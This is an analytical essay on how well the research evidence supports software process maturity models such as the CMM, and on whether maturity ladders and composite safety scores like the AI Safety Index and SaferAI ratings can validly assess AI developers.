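Harter and colleagues used a probit model, which estimates the probability that a defect is severe once someone has found it:

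P(severe) = Φ(β₀ + β₁ × size + β₂ × complexity + β₃ × ambiguity + β₄ × CMM level + interactions)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Ambiguity is how unclear the customer's requirements were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The interactions allow the effect of a rise in CMM level to differ between, say, large and small projects. The production version also accounts for how severe the product's defects were during development.

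The model deals with the share of defects that are severe and can't show how many defects there were. If an organisation went from 100 defects, 60 of them severe, to 200 defects, 90 of them severe, the share would fall from 60% to 45% while the number of severe defects rose by half. At Hewlett-Packard, the severe share rose although the software had improved, according to figures that Harter and colleagues quote. Over nine years, its defect density fell to a sixth of its initial level, but its critical and serious defects fell only to two-fifths of theirs. Harter and colleagues rely on earlier work, including the study of 30 products, for evidence that higher CMM levels also reduce the total number of defects.

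The coefficient on CMM level was −0.069 for development defects (p = 0.03) and −0.370 for production defects (p < 0.01). In an average project, one more level therefore cut the probability that a defect was severe by about 3 percentage points in development and 14 in production. The model's estimates differ widely between kinds of project:

| Kind of project | Severe share in development, Level 1 | Level 5 | Severe share in production, Level 1 | Level 5 |
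|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 63.6% | 52.8% | 80.0% | 26.2% |
| Simple | 61.3% | 60.2% | 76.7% | 36.9% |
| Complex | 65.8% | 45.4% | 83.0% | 17.4% |
| Small | 58.1% | 61.3% | 78.7% | 33.2% |
| Large | 68.9% | 44.3% | 81.2% | 20.0% |
| Clear requirements | 64.0% | 46.6% | 77.8% | 23.6% |
| Ambiguous requirements | 63.2% | 59.0% | 82.0% | 28.9% |

During development, the share of defects that were severe fell a great deal at higher CMM levels in complex projects, large projects and projects with clear requirements. It barely fell in simple projects and rose slightly in small ones. It also fell little in projects with ambiguous requirements, and Harter and colleagues reason that even a disciplined team will struggle to interpret a poorly written requirement. In production, the share fell steeply for every kind of project, and ambiguity made no significant difference.

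The development result is fragile because it depends on statistical adjustments. Before any adjustment, the correlation between CMM level and severity was −0.009, which is practically zero. With size, complexity and ambiguity in the model, the coefficient was −0.046 (p = 0.10), and it became statistically significant only when the interactions were added. Even then, the p-value is one-tailed, so it tests only for an effect in the expected direction, and a two-tailed test would double it to about 0.06. Adjusting is reasonable, since the organisation took on more complex work as its level rose, and harder projects could have hidden an improvement. The production finding is more robust, with a correlation of −0.15 before any adjustment.

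The estimates for Level 5 also depend on the shape of the fitted curve, because at least half of the development defects came from work at Level 2 or below. The 7,545 defects came from about 70 products, judging by the averages in the paper. All the defects in one product share its maturity level, size and complexity, so they are not independent tests of the CMM. Harter and colleagues do not say whether their p-values allow for this, and if the p-values don't, the results are less certain than they look.

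### Comparing companies

A study inside one organisation holds many things constant, such as the programming language and the management structure. It can't show whether a Level 3 company generally writes better software than a Level 1 company. Shah, Morisio and Torchiano (2012), in *The Impact of Process Maturity on Defect Density*, compared 61 industrial projects, some from companies with a CMMI appraisal and some from companies without one. Shah (2014), in *Empirical Characterization of Software Quality*, gives the detailed figures:

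| Group | Projects | Mean defects per thousand lines | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CMMI appraisal | 29 | 13.5 | 1.44 |
| CMMI appraisal, any level | 32 | 12.5 | 1.86 |
| Level 1 | 9 | 13.9 | 0.25 |
| Level 3 | 14 | 12.1 | 2.2 |
| Level 5 | 9 | 11.7 | 1.42 |

The difference between companies with and without an appraisal was not significant (p = 0.745). This is a poor test of the CMMI, though, because nine of the 32 appraised projects were at Level 1, which an organisation gets without any of the required practices. The 23 projects at Levels 3 and 5 averaged 11.9 defects per thousand lines, 1.6 fewer than the projects without an appraisal. Projects at Level 3 did significantly better than those at Level 1 (p = 0.002), but Levels 3 and 5 did not differ significantly (p = 0.3).

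Shah and colleagues examined 61 projects and concluded that maturity affects quality, but less "than one might expect". Average defect density was 16% lower at Level 5 than at Level 1. The data came from the consultant Capers Jones's firm. Figures he has published elsewhere imply a 93% drop, from 0.75 delivered defects per thousand lines of code at Level 1 to 0.05 at Level 5.

The two figures may measure different things. Jones counted delivered defects, the ones still in the product when customers receive it. Shah defines defect density by the defects found, although the 2012 paper refers to delivered defects. If mature companies make nearly as many mistakes as others but catch most of them before release, their density of found defects would be only slightly lower, while their density of delivered defects, which buyers mainly care about, would be much lower.

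The spread of the results is also odd. The CMM's designers expected results to vary less as maturity rose, but the nine Level 1 projects have almost identical results, with a standard deviation of 0.25, while the Level 3 results vary nine times as much. Projects run by improvisation ought to differ more than that. Someone may have estimated the Level 1 figures instead of counting defects, but Shah had no control over how the companies collected their data and does not establish whether this happened.

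Shah also analysed 93 NASA projects. Average defect density was 49.9 for projects with low process maturity, 43.2 for medium and 36.3 for high. Only the difference between low and medium was statistically significant, although the difference between medium and high was about as large.

Other results are consistent with a modest, uneven benefit. In a study reviewed by El Emam and Goldenson, McGarry and colleagues compared process ratings with performance in 15 projects at one company. They found no strong evidence that the ratings predicted performance, though all the relationships were in the expected direction. With 15 projects, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

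Krishnan and Kellner found a clearer relationship inside another company. Projects that followed more of the CMM's practices delivered fewer defects, even after the researchers allowed for product size and staff ability. Each further improvement in process removed fewer defects than the last. The early report by Harter and colleagues describes the same pattern. El Emam and Goldenson caution that this pattern may be partly a floor effect, because a product can't have fewer than zero defects.

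Gopal and colleagues studied 34 projects at two Indian firms and found that the effect depended on which practices a firm adopted. Training, peer review and defect prevention were associated with less rework but more effort overall. Requirements management, planning and similar technical practices were associated with less effort but longer schedules. A single maturity level covers both groups of practices, so a buyer could not tell from it which of these results to expect.

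Projects at Level 5, the highest CMM level, can still differ widely. *Software Effort, Quality and Cycle Time* (Agrawal and Chari, 2007) studied 37 projects at four Level 5 organisations. Most factors that earlier research had linked to effort, quality and development time mattered less in these projects, which suggests that a mature process makes results more uniform. But the researchers' defect forecasts were still off by about 49% on average. Because every project was at Level 5, the study can't show whether lower levels do worse.

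Goldenson (2007) presented survey results in which almost half of the respondents from the most mature organisations (Levels 4 and 5) said their organisations tracked quality attributes only occasionally, even though measurement is supposed to distinguish those levels. An expert interviewed for TechTarget's *CMMI* said that a mature process does not mean an absence of defects, and that the model is "not a quality standard".

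### Budgets, schedules and small firms

El Emam and Goldenson tested the CMM's promise of results closer to target by reanalysing data on US Air Force contracts. They used 25 observations from contractors at Levels 1 to 3 and calculated a cost index for each:

cost index = budgeted cost of the work completed / actual cost of that work

An index of 1 means that the work cost what the contractor had planned. El Emam and Goldenson argued that the original analysis was wrong to score contractors higher for coming in under budget, because the CMM predicts that they will come in on budget. They therefore measured how far each index was from 1 in either direction.

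By this measure, higher levels were associated with much more accurate budgets (p = 0.0001). In the listed data, the median distance from 1 was 0.76 at Level 1, 0.22 at Level 2 and 0.05 at Level 3. The result for schedules was weaker (p = 0.098), with no visible gain from Level 2 to Level 3, where the median distance was about 0.05 at both levels. Only three of the 25 observations came from Level 1. If contractors simply predicted costs better, the finding would also not show that their software worked better.

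Goldenson and Herbsleb asked people in appraised organisations to rate their organisation's performance. Respondents from organisations at higher CMM levels gave better ratings for schedules, product quality, productivity, customer satisfaction and morale, but the difference for budgets was not significant.

El Emam and Birk tested the continuous standard ISO/IEC 15504 with data from an international trial of 70 assessments of 44 organisations between 1996 and 1998. Assessors rated how well projects carried out three processes: design, coding, and integration and testing. The sponsor of each assessment, or someone the sponsor chose, then rated the project's performance in six respects on a scale from poor to excellent. El Emam and Birk accepted a relationship only if the correlation was at least 0.3 and statistically significant.

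In organisations with more than 50 IT staff, 7 of the 18 possible relationships between processes and results passed. Better design processes were associated with better results on everything except productivity. Better coding was associated with keeping to budgets, and better integration and testing were associated with higher productivity. In smaller organisations, only the relationship between design and keeping to schedules passed.

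El Emam and Birk suggest that the standard may be unsuited to small organisations, or that formal processes may matter less there. The small samples may also explain the result. With only 18 projects from small organisations for each process, a correlation had to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant. Two other studies found that size made no difference, and an older one found that standard processes were associated with success in small organisations but not in large ones.

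Even a relationship that met El Emam and Birk's standard could be modest. With a correlation of 0.3, the process rating accounts for 9% of the variation in performance ratings. They considered this standard reasonable because many other things affect whether a project succeeds, but it leaves a buyer very uncertain about how any one contractor will perform.

### Did the levels cause the improvement?

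El Emam and Goldenson concluded in 1999 that none of the studies they had reviewed established that better processes caused better performance. Later studies do not settle the question either, because an organisation that spends ten years moving from Level 1 to Level 3 also gains experience, better tools and a better understanding of its customer. At one NASA contractor, defect rates and productivity improved steadily over 14 years, independently of improvement work based on the CMM. Development times and effort estimates did improve significantly after that work began, so the CMM may have helped with those but not with defect rates or productivity.

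The twenty-year study has the same problem, because its model does not control for the passage of time. The organisation fell from Level 3 to Level 2 in the thirteenth year and recovered in the next, and Harter and colleagues report that the share of defects that were severe moved in the opposite direction to the level over the whole period. This is weak evidence that the passage of time does not explain the result, since experience and tools rarely get worse and then better within two years. But there was only one such dip, and its cause, such as the loss of key staff, could have affected both the appraisal and the software.

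Harter and colleagues also found that a team's experience, turnover and size had no significant effect on the severity of defects. But Shah found that programmers' experience with the application, the platform and the language was significantly related to defect density. Other research that El Emam and Goldenson cite links quality to the ability of the lead architect and to automated tools. Some critics argued that software succeeds only through the heroic efforts of dedicated teams, although the CMM regards reliance on such efforts as a sign of immaturity.

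The strongest favourable studies may not be independent. Both the study of 30 products and the study of 7,545 defects seem to cover software for managing materials or inventory, built by the systems integration division of a large IT company. If it was the same division, the two studies show good results at only one organisation. Harter and colleagues acknowledge that the severity findings come from one organisation and may not hold in others.

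Companies are also more likely to publish successes than failures. The Chinese software company Neusoft reported that its defects fell from 0.85 to 0.1 per thousand lines of code between 2000 and 2005 as it adopted the CMMI. A company that spent as much and saw no improvement would have little reason to publish that. El Emam and Goldenson note that every case study they cite is a success story. Such cases show that improvement is possible, but not how often it happens.

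Immature organisations also supply little data, because keeping defect records is itself part of maturity. In one survey, fewer than 75 of 300 measurement programmes started since 1980 counted as successful by 1990. Jones's company filled gaps by asking project teams to reconstruct missing figures from memory, and by estimating defects from similar companies that did count them. If researchers leave immature organisations out instead, they compare good companies with very good ones, which understates the benefit of maturity and can hide it. Published success stories exaggerate the benefit, and nobody knows which error is larger.

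Defect counts can mislead even when organisations report them honestly. An organisation that introduces peer review will find defects it used to miss, so its recorded defect count may rise even as its software improves. This is a particular risk for studies that count defects found during development. Defects that users report after release are a fairer test, but their number also depends on how many people use the product and how heavily they use it.

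Where no measurements existed, researchers asked managers how well their organisations performed. A manager who has just sponsored a successful appraisal has reason to think the organisation performs well, and may rate it accordingly. In the ISO/IEC 15504 trials, assessors rated the processes and sponsors rated the performance. This is better than asking one person to rate both, but the sponsors may have known how the assessment was going.

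*Evaluation and Measurement of Software Process Improvement* (Unterkalmsteiner, Gorschek and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 148 papers published between 1991 and 2008 to describe how researchers and companies evaluated improvement programmes. It therefore does not give a single estimate of the effect of a CMM level.

A purchasing officer may not need to know whether reaching Level 3 improves a company's software. If capable companies tend both to reach Level 3 and to write good software, the level helps identify them even if the appraisal changed nothing. A manager deciding whether to spend money on reaching Level 3 does need to know, because copying the practices of capable companies may not make the company capable. The evidence supports the purchasing officer's use better than the manager's, provided that the officer treats the level as one clue among several. It is also stronger for steps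 between the lower levels than for the step from Level 3 to Level 5, and stronger for large organisations than for small ones.

### Would the same test work for AI safety?

None of these studies looked at AI developers, so any lesson for safety ratings is an inference. One encouraging finding is that maturity seemed to help most in large organisations and on large, complex projects. The leading AI developers are large organisations that build very complex systems, so if disciplined processes reduce risk anywhere, they might well do so there.

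AI models lack clear requirements, which is less encouraging. An inventory system has a specification, so a tester can say whether a wrong stock total is a defect and how serious it is. People disagree about what a general-purpose AI model should refuse to do, and a developer can't list every situation the model will have to handle well. In this respect, AI development resembles the projects with ambiguous requirements, where a higher CMM level barely changed the share of development defects that were severe. The production results give some reason for optimism, since maturity helped there whether or not the requirements were clear.

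AI developers could count failures too, such as harmful answers, successful attempts to get around safeguards, and damage done by AI agents. But the CMM studies were possible because a developer and its customer recorded every known defect and agreed on its severity under a contract. Many of the people harmed by an AI system are not its customers, and the company may never hear from them. Attackers also search for flaws in AI models and share what they find, so one remaining flaw may do more harm than a hundred fixed ones would have. A falling count of failures would therefore be weaker evidence that an AI system is safe than a falling defect count was that inventory software was good.

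The AI Safety Index also covers only nine companies, so a correlation between scores and harm would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant. Few of the software studies suggest a relationship that strong. Researchers could get more data by following many products within each company, as Harter and colleagues did, but they would need a separate safety rating for each product or period. They would also have to account for technology that changes much faster than an inventory system that used one programming language for twenty years.

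Mandatory reporting could be one way around the shortage of records. The Air Force required all its contractors to report costs and schedules in the same format, so researchers had figures for weak contractors as well as strong ones. A similar rule for AI developers would have to cover minor failures as well as disasters, because disasters are probably too rare to test whether a safety score predicts anything.

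## Are the steps of a maturity ladder real stages?

Organisations at higher CMM levels usually produced software with fewer defects, but a plain checklist might have predicted this equally well. If good practices reduce defects, an organisation with fifteen of them should do better than one with five, whatever order it adopted them in. People who arrange practices into levels also assume that organisations acquire practices in a particular order, that the practices of one stage arrive together, and that a practice adopted too early tends to fail. If these assumptions are wrong, a level is a poor summary of what an organisation does and a poor guide to what it should do next.

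### Nolan's stages of computing

Management researchers had tested another ladder before the CMM existed. In 1973 Richard Nolan looked at how spending on computing had grown at three firms. Each budget seemed to follow an S-shaped curve, and Nolan used the points where the curve bent to mark off four stages, which he called initiation, contagion, control and integration. In the integration stage, a firm plans its computing well, keeps costs under control and has knowledgeable users. Nolan and his colleagues later added two more stages, data administration and maturity, and turned the description into advice for managers. El Emam and Goldenson recount that textbooks came to present the stages as a well-grounded theory.

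If the stages were real, a firm's budget, planning and users should have reached each one at about the same time. Drury (1983), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Stages of DP Growth*, could not validate Nolan's stage hypothesis with his full set of benchmarks, although individual benchmarks were related to various management issues. *A Critique of the Stage Hypothesis* (1984) summarised seven studies and concluded that they cast considerable doubt on it. One review that El Emam and Goldenson quote found that the maturity criteria "do not reliably move together, or even always in the same direction". A firm with the planning of one stage and the users of another would not fit any single stage.

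King and Kraemer, in *Evolution and Organizational Information Systems*, judged many of the assumptions in Nolan's model "empirically weak and intuitively implausible". The published version of their paper attributes the lack of independent validation partly to faults in the model's logic. Even so, Watkins, in *Analysing Stages of IT Development*, lists several later writers who based their own ladders on Nolan's. He cites one explanation, that no other model set out explicitly how computing departments develop over time.

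### The order of the practices

Watts Humphrey developed the stages behind the CMM independently of Nolan. The case for their order is that successful software organisations had improved in this sequence, and that the early practices give the later ones a stable foundation.

Researchers can test the order by asking many organisations which practices they have. If the order is right, an organisation that has adopted a Level 3 practice should nearly always have the Level 2 practices as well. A common way to formalise this idea is the Rasch model, which psychologists use for exam questions:

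P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

Here *a* is how advanced the organisation is and *d* is how difficult the practice is. When the two are equal, the organisation has a 50% chance of having the practice. If the official ladder is right, every Level 2 practice should have a lower *d* than every Level 3 practice. *Measuring Software Engineering Evolution* reports that answers to Humphrey's questions fit a Rasch model, so the practices could be ordered from easy to hard. But the resulting order was an alternative to the official framework.

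El Emam and Goldenson describe a study that tested Humphrey's original order directly. It concluded that the order seemed "arbitrary", and derived a new one from the answers. Counting the questions in its first five steps shows how far the two orders differ:

| Step in the derived order | Official Level 2 questions | Official Level 3 questions | Official Level 4 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
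| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

"Arbitrary" seems a little harsh, since questions from the higher official levels tend to come later. But the official levels are thoroughly mixed in the first three steps. Reviews of code and designs, which Humphrey put at Level 3, appear in the first step. A configuration control function for each project, which he put at Level 2, appears only in the third. A contractor with good reviews but no configuration control function would officially have been at Level 1, though it was following the usual path.

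The usual path may not be the best one, because the sample was not limited to successful organisations. The study also tested the 1980s framework, which the Software Engineering Institute later revised. An unpublished study of ISO/IEC 15504, the continuous standard, found that organisations did follow that standard's order. But those organisations had joined a trial of the standard and were probably already using it to guide their work. When organisations follow a model's order because the model prescribes it, their behaviour is no longer good evidence that the order is right.

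### Do the practices rise together?

Software assessors assumed that maturity is a single trait, and principal components analysis can check this. It finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together across organisations. If maturity were a single trait, one group would account for most of the variation in the ratings.

El Emam applied this method to the capability scale of ISO/IEC 15504 and found that the levels formed two groups. Levels 1 to 3 cover carrying out a process, planning it and making it standard. Levels 4 and 5 cover managing the process with measurements and numerical targets. *The Internal Consistency of Key Process Areas in the Capability Maturity Model* (Jung and Goldenson, 2002) reports that a later analysis of 691 process ratings confirmed the split. A single capability level therefore combines two separate aspects of capability. For example, a team that measures its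 testing carefully but has no standard process stays at Level 2, and a buyer who sees only the level will not learn about the measurement.

Studies of the CMM differ on how many groups its practices form. Bill Curtis, who helped write the CMM, surveyed staff in three organisations and found seven. El Emam and Goldenson reanalysed another researcher's data on 50 organisations and found three, which cut across the levels. One group combined peer review, from Level 3, with project planning and quality assurance, from Level 2. Another combined requirements management, also from Level 2, with two other Level 3 areas. The two studies used different questions and different respondents, so their results are hard to reconcile, but neither supports a single dimension.

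Jung and Goldenson had far more data, from 676 full appraisals between 2000 and 2002, and their results appear to support the ladder much more strongly. The Level 2 areas formed one group, the Level 3 areas a second, and the Level 4 and 5 areas a third.

Parts of this result rest on very few organisations, though. In the 156 appraisals that covered Levels 2 to 4, only one organisation was at Level 1. The other 155 had by definition passed all five Level 2 areas in the analysis, so those areas group together because one organisation failed them all. The 408 appraisals covering Levels 2 and 3 are a better test, with 26 organisations at Level 1 and 94 at Level 2. Only eight of the 78 organisations assessed on every level were at exactly Level 4. With so few, Levels 4 and 5 could easily have looked like one step even if they are distinct.

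The practices of a level may also have appeared together because the CMM grouped them, and a larger sample would not remove this circularity. An organisation got credit for Level 3 only when it had every Level 3 practice, so it had good reason to adopt them together. The sample was also self-selected, and Jung and Goldenson think the ratings were probably consistent because well-trained assessors applied a well-understood model.

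### Bach's critique and Curtis's reply

James Bach, a software process specialist who had worked at Borland, made the best-known attack on the CMM in *The Immaturity of CMM* (1994). He objected that the levels had no formal theory behind them and were based on the experience of knowledgeable people, so other knowledgeable people could draw up a different ladder with an equal claim to be right. He thought the CMM's success stories could just as well show that people who work together can achieve things, whichever model they use.

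Curtis, in *A Mature View of the CMM*, replied that the model is based on a theory from quality management in other industries. Its main principle is that nobody can improve a process they can't repeat. A golf instructor has to get a beginner to swing the same way twice before correcting the swing. The principle is a sensible reason to put repeatability near the bottom, but it doesn't explain why peer review should come a level after configuration management, or why there should be five levels.

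Bach thought his most powerful argument was that many successful companies should not exist according to the CMM. Microsoft, Apple, Lotus and Borland rarely managed their requirements as formally as Level 2 demands, so they would probably all have been at Level 1, along with any failed start-up. Curtis answered that most of the companies that once sold software for personal computers had disappeared. The survivors were notorious for late and faulty products, and some would promise only that the disk itself had no defects. Neither compared how often companies fail at different levels, which would have settled the matter. Bach's examples do show that a company can prosper at Level 1, but it can do so while selling unreliable software, so commercial success is the wrong test for anyone interested in safety.

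Bach also pointed to IBM, which reportedly scored high on maturity but had badly mishandled a major project for the Federal Aviation Administration. Curtis said that IBM officials had blamed the trouble on bypassing their own standard processes to meet an unrealistic schedule. That may be true, but if every failure by a mature organisation counts as a lapse from its process, no failure can count against the model. Buyers also need to know whether a supplier will keep to its process under pressure, and IBM's maturity level evidently did not predict that.

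Bach complained that the CMM treats a good process as a substitute for talent. He compared software to chess, where nobody has written down a procedure that lets a person reliably play well. Curtis replied that the CMM is about coordinating talented people, and that the institute was developing a separate model for recruiting and keeping them. He added that an organisation that depends on a hero can repeat its success only by assigning the same hero again.

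Bach and Curtis disagreed less than they seemed to about skipping steps. Bach wrote that the CMM does not allow it, and asked why defect prevention belonged at Level 5 when Borland already held reviews after each project to learn from its mistakes. Curtis said that no rule stops an organisation from adopting a practice early, but that a practice from two or more levels up may be dropped or used badly. Peer review, for example, is among the first things dropped when managers impose an absurd schedule, so an organisation should first learn to make commitments it can keep. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) likewise describes immature organisations that cut reviews and testing when projects fall behind.

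The same mechanism could plausibly operate at an AI developer. Excellent tests for dangerous capabilities will do little good if the safety team can't delay a release long enough to run them. But this argument supports one prerequisite, not a whole ladder. The aerospace company AlliedSignal reported that business demands often required it to make improvements in a different order from the CMM's. None of this evidence compares organisations that skipped a step with similar ones that didn't.

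Curtis also said that the CMM's designers meant it for established organisations whose customers expect reliable products on time, not for advanced research laboratories. The leading AI developers are both, so it is harder to say whether this kind of ladder suits them.

### Two invented AI developers

An example shows how the staged rule affects information. Suppose someone builds a three-level ladder for AI developers. Assessors score each practice from 0 to 100 and count it as in place at 50 or more. Every company starts at Level 1, and because the ladder is staged, one missing practice can keep a company from moving up.

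| Practice | Assigned level | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual signature sheet for the safety policy | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Named executive responsible for safety | 2 | 90 | 90 |
| Log of safety incidents | 2 | 80 | 80 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | 3 | 95 | 50 |
| Testing by outside experts | 3 | 90 | 50 |
| **Resulting level** | | **1** | **3** |

Alder tests its models far better than Birch does, but it is two levels lower because it has not filed a signature sheet. Alder could reach Level 3 this afternoon by filing the sheet, without changing its testing, while Birch could spend a year raising its testing score from 50 to 95 and stay at the same level. A continuous model would report the rows of the table as a profile, which shows that Birch's weakness is testing and Alder's is the missing signature sheet.

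Real CMM assessors had more room for judgement than this, because they rated whether an organisation met 52 broader goals rather than looking for individual documents. They still rated each goal as satisfied or not, and one failed goal was enough to keep an organisation from reaching a level. Curtis wrote that the institute trained contractor evaluators to compare bidders' strengths and weaknesses instead of scoring levels.

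The all-or-nothing rule would make much more sense if Alder instead kept no record of which version of a model it had tested. Its excellent results might then belong to a model that it never released, and the low level would be a fair warning. The rule depends on correctly deciding which practices are indispensable, and the evidence on ordering gives little reason to trust experts to do that without data.

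### Ladders for AI governance

There is much less evidence for AI ladders than there eventually was for the CMM. Some of the most striking numbers come from *Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026), which presents the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model for businesses that are losing track of their AI agents, for instance because departments deploy duplicate agents or leave old ones running with no owner. Acharya ran 750 simulations across five business scenarios and the model's five levels. Simulated organisations at Levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents than those at Level 1, and every difference between levels was statistically significant.

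To run such a simulation, a programmer has to specify how governance affects incidents. Suppose the programmer assumes that Level 1 companies average 20 incidents a year and that each higher level halves this number, leaving 1.25 at Level 5. After a few hundred runs with some random variation, the simulation will show about 94% fewer incidents at Level 5 than at Level 1, with a tiny p-value. If the programmer had assumed that incidents double with each level, the same number of runs would have made governance look dangerous, again with a tiny p-value. The p-value shows only that random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference. More runs will shrink the p-value without adding any information about real companies.

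A simulation can still help work out what a set of assumptions implies, especially when many agents interact in ways that are hard to foresee. But it can support a claim about actual incidents only if its inputs come from measurements of governance and incidents at real organisations. Acharya's effect also calls for caution because it is far larger than the difference in defects that Shah and colleagues found between real software projects at Levels 1 and 5.

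Other AI ladders have different kinds of support, according to their own designers and to the survey in *AgentStripes*:

| Ladder | What it grades | Published support |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model | How a business governs its AI agents | 750 simulation runs |
| ACMM | How well a codebase supports AI-assisted development | One practitioner's report on four months of use |
| Agent Maturity Compass | An individual AI agent | No independent validation found by the survey |
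| AdversLLM | Practices for applications built on language models | A comparison of two companies |
| CASE maturity model | Control of agents, from one agent to a whole fleet | Scores for 35 public deployments, all in the lowest band |
| Authority Maturity Model | Who or what may make decisions in a business | None yet |

*The CASE Framework* at least uses evidence about 35 real deployments, but all of them fell into the lowest band. The evidence therefore can't show whether organisations reach the higher levels in the proposed order, or whether they have fewer failures once they do. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), which proposes the Authority Maturity Model, offers the model's six levels for "use and critique, not as an empirically validated instrument", and predicts that their boundaries will change once organisations have tried them.

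Some ladders also combine how well AI is governed with how much it is given to do. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) presents its maturity model as a way to make progress in governance measurable. Its Level 2 adds shared access controls and logging, which are safeguards. At Level 4, a central system sets priorities and coordinates many agents across a hospital's work. Moving up therefore means giving AI more to do as well as governing it better, so a hospital that kept to a few simple, well-supervised tools would be rated immature. The extra autonomy at higher levels could create more risk than the extra governance removes.

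### The case for having steps at all

Maturity ladders remain in use despite weak evidence partly because they help managers decide what to improve first. Most organisations can work on only a few improvements at a time, and a list of fifty good practices doesn't show them where to start. In the ISO/IEC 15504 trials, 93% of assessment sponsors agreed that the assessment had given valuable direction about priorities. More than 80% of respondents in a CMM survey said the same about the order of improvements. These answers show that people liked having an order, but they would probably have liked a different sensible order too.

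Organisations that knew their next step did not always take it. In the same CMM survey, which covered organisations at least a year after their appraisals, 70% of respondents said their organisation had had moderate, limited or little success in acting on the findings, and about a quarter said nothing much had changed. But only 4% called the appraisal counterproductive, and 84% rejected the complaint that the work had become more rigid or bureaucratic. These answers give little support to Bach's fear that the CMM would stifle organisations, although the companies he worried about most were the least likely to use it.

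El Emam and Goldenson advise treating the prescribed path as a suggestion and changing the order when another makes more sense for the business. Curtis similarly called the CMM a set of guidelines whose priorities should match the situation. By 1999 even Bach accepted the CMM as a useful list of issues, though he still rejected it as a philosophy of engineering.

The slow pace of climbing is also a problem for AI developers. Software organisations took a median of 25 months to get from Level 1 to Level 2, and another 25 to reach Level 3. Anthropic replaced the May 2025 version of its safety framework after nine months. An AI developer that climbed at the same pace as the software organisations could spend four years completing a list of practices written for much weaker models.

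## How much of a composite score comes from its makers' choices?

Unlike a maturity ladder, a composite score does not depend on a claim about the order in which organisations should adopt practices, so the weak evidence for stages does not count against it. But its makers have to decide how much weight to give each practice, usually with no theory to guide them. *Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011) calls this kind of composite a "mashup index" because its producer can choose the components and weights freely, limited only by the available data. The paper contrasts it with gross domestic product, which adds up goods and services using their market prices as weights. Whistleblower protection and plans to control very advanced AI have no market price, so AI safety scores are mashups too.

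The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides building a composite score into ten steps. Five of the decisions in this process can change a company's score even if the company stays the same: which indicators to include, how to put them on a common scale, how to fill gaps in the evidence, how to weight the indicators, and how to combine them.

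### Which indicators count

The OECD advises makers of an index to define what they want to measure before they look at the available data. It also warns against mixing inputs with outputs. For example, if an innovation index added research spending to the number of new products, a country that spent a lot and invented little would look innovative. To measure performance, the index should count only the products, or the products per unit of spending.

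The AI Safety Index combines inputs, such as safety research and whistleblowing policies, with measures closer to outputs, such as benchmark results and serious incidents. Including inputs makes sense because an index of outputs alone could give a top score to a careless company that had not yet caused a catastrophe. But the combined score is better evidence of responsible conduct than of results.

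Leaving an indicator out gives it a weight of zero. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. Its reviewers look instead at how companies assess cybersecurity risks. A company that doubled its security budget would therefore not directly raise its score, even though a stolen model could do as much harm as a released one.

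The choice of indicators can also reverse the order of two companies. Meta leads Google DeepMind by 21% to 20% in SaferAI's ratings because Meta's safety framework is more explicit about modelling risks and monitoring models after release. Other scorecards put DeepMind ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute this to those scorecards' broader indicators, such as safety research and model documentation.

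### One scale for everything

Makers commonly rescale indicators from 0 to 1 to make them comparable, but they can also subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation, or replace values with ranks. The OECD notes that one extreme value can distort the 0-to-1 method, while ranks discard how far apart countries are.

SaferAI's four dimensions are already percentages, and its researchers average them as they stand. Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 changes which company comes first:

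| | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, published | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | **34.25** |
| OpenAI, published | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33.25 |
| Lowest of the twelve companies | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 | |
| Highest of the twelve companies | 32 | 28 | 41 | 49 | |
| Anthropic, rescaled | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
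| OpenAI, rescaled | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.67 | **0.90** |

Anthropic's main advantage is 14 points in governance, where companies' scores differ most. That is a third of the range of governance scores. OpenAI's 7-point advantage in risk analysis is almost as large a share of the much narrower range there. Dividing scores by their standard deviation instead of their range also puts OpenAI first.

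SaferAI still has a good reason not to rescale its percentages, because they measure each company against a fixed checklist. Rescaled scores depend on which other companies are in the group. Suppose a thirteenth company scored 60% for risk analysis and fell within the existing range on everything else. OpenAI's rescaled advantage in risk analysis would shrink, and Anthropic would return to first place by 0.76 to 0.75, although neither company had changed its framework.

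The AI Safety Index has a different scale problem, because the step from F to D- is worth 0.7 grade points while every other step is worth 0.3 or 0.4. A reviewer who raises a company from F to D- therefore adds about twice as much to its score as one who raises it from C to C+.

### Gaps in the evidence

Missing information can bias a result, depending on why it is missing. The OECD gives the example of a survey question about income. If people skip it at random, an analyst can leave them out and lose only some precision. If rich people are more likely to skip it, the remaining answers understate average income, and no statistical test will reveal the problem.

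AI developers' silence probably resembles that of the rich people, because a company that skipped its safety tests has more reason to keep quiet than one that ran them. If an assessor left out undocumented items and averaged the rest, a company could raise its score by withholding its worst results. Stelling and colleagues avoid this by giving 0% to anything a framework does not mention. That is correct for a rating of written commitments, but as an estimate of what the company does, 0% would be the most pessimistic possible guess.

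Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had to make this decision for themselves. Some found "not much to evaluate" about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. The lack of reports could mean that these companies treat whistleblowers well or that no one has dared to come forward.

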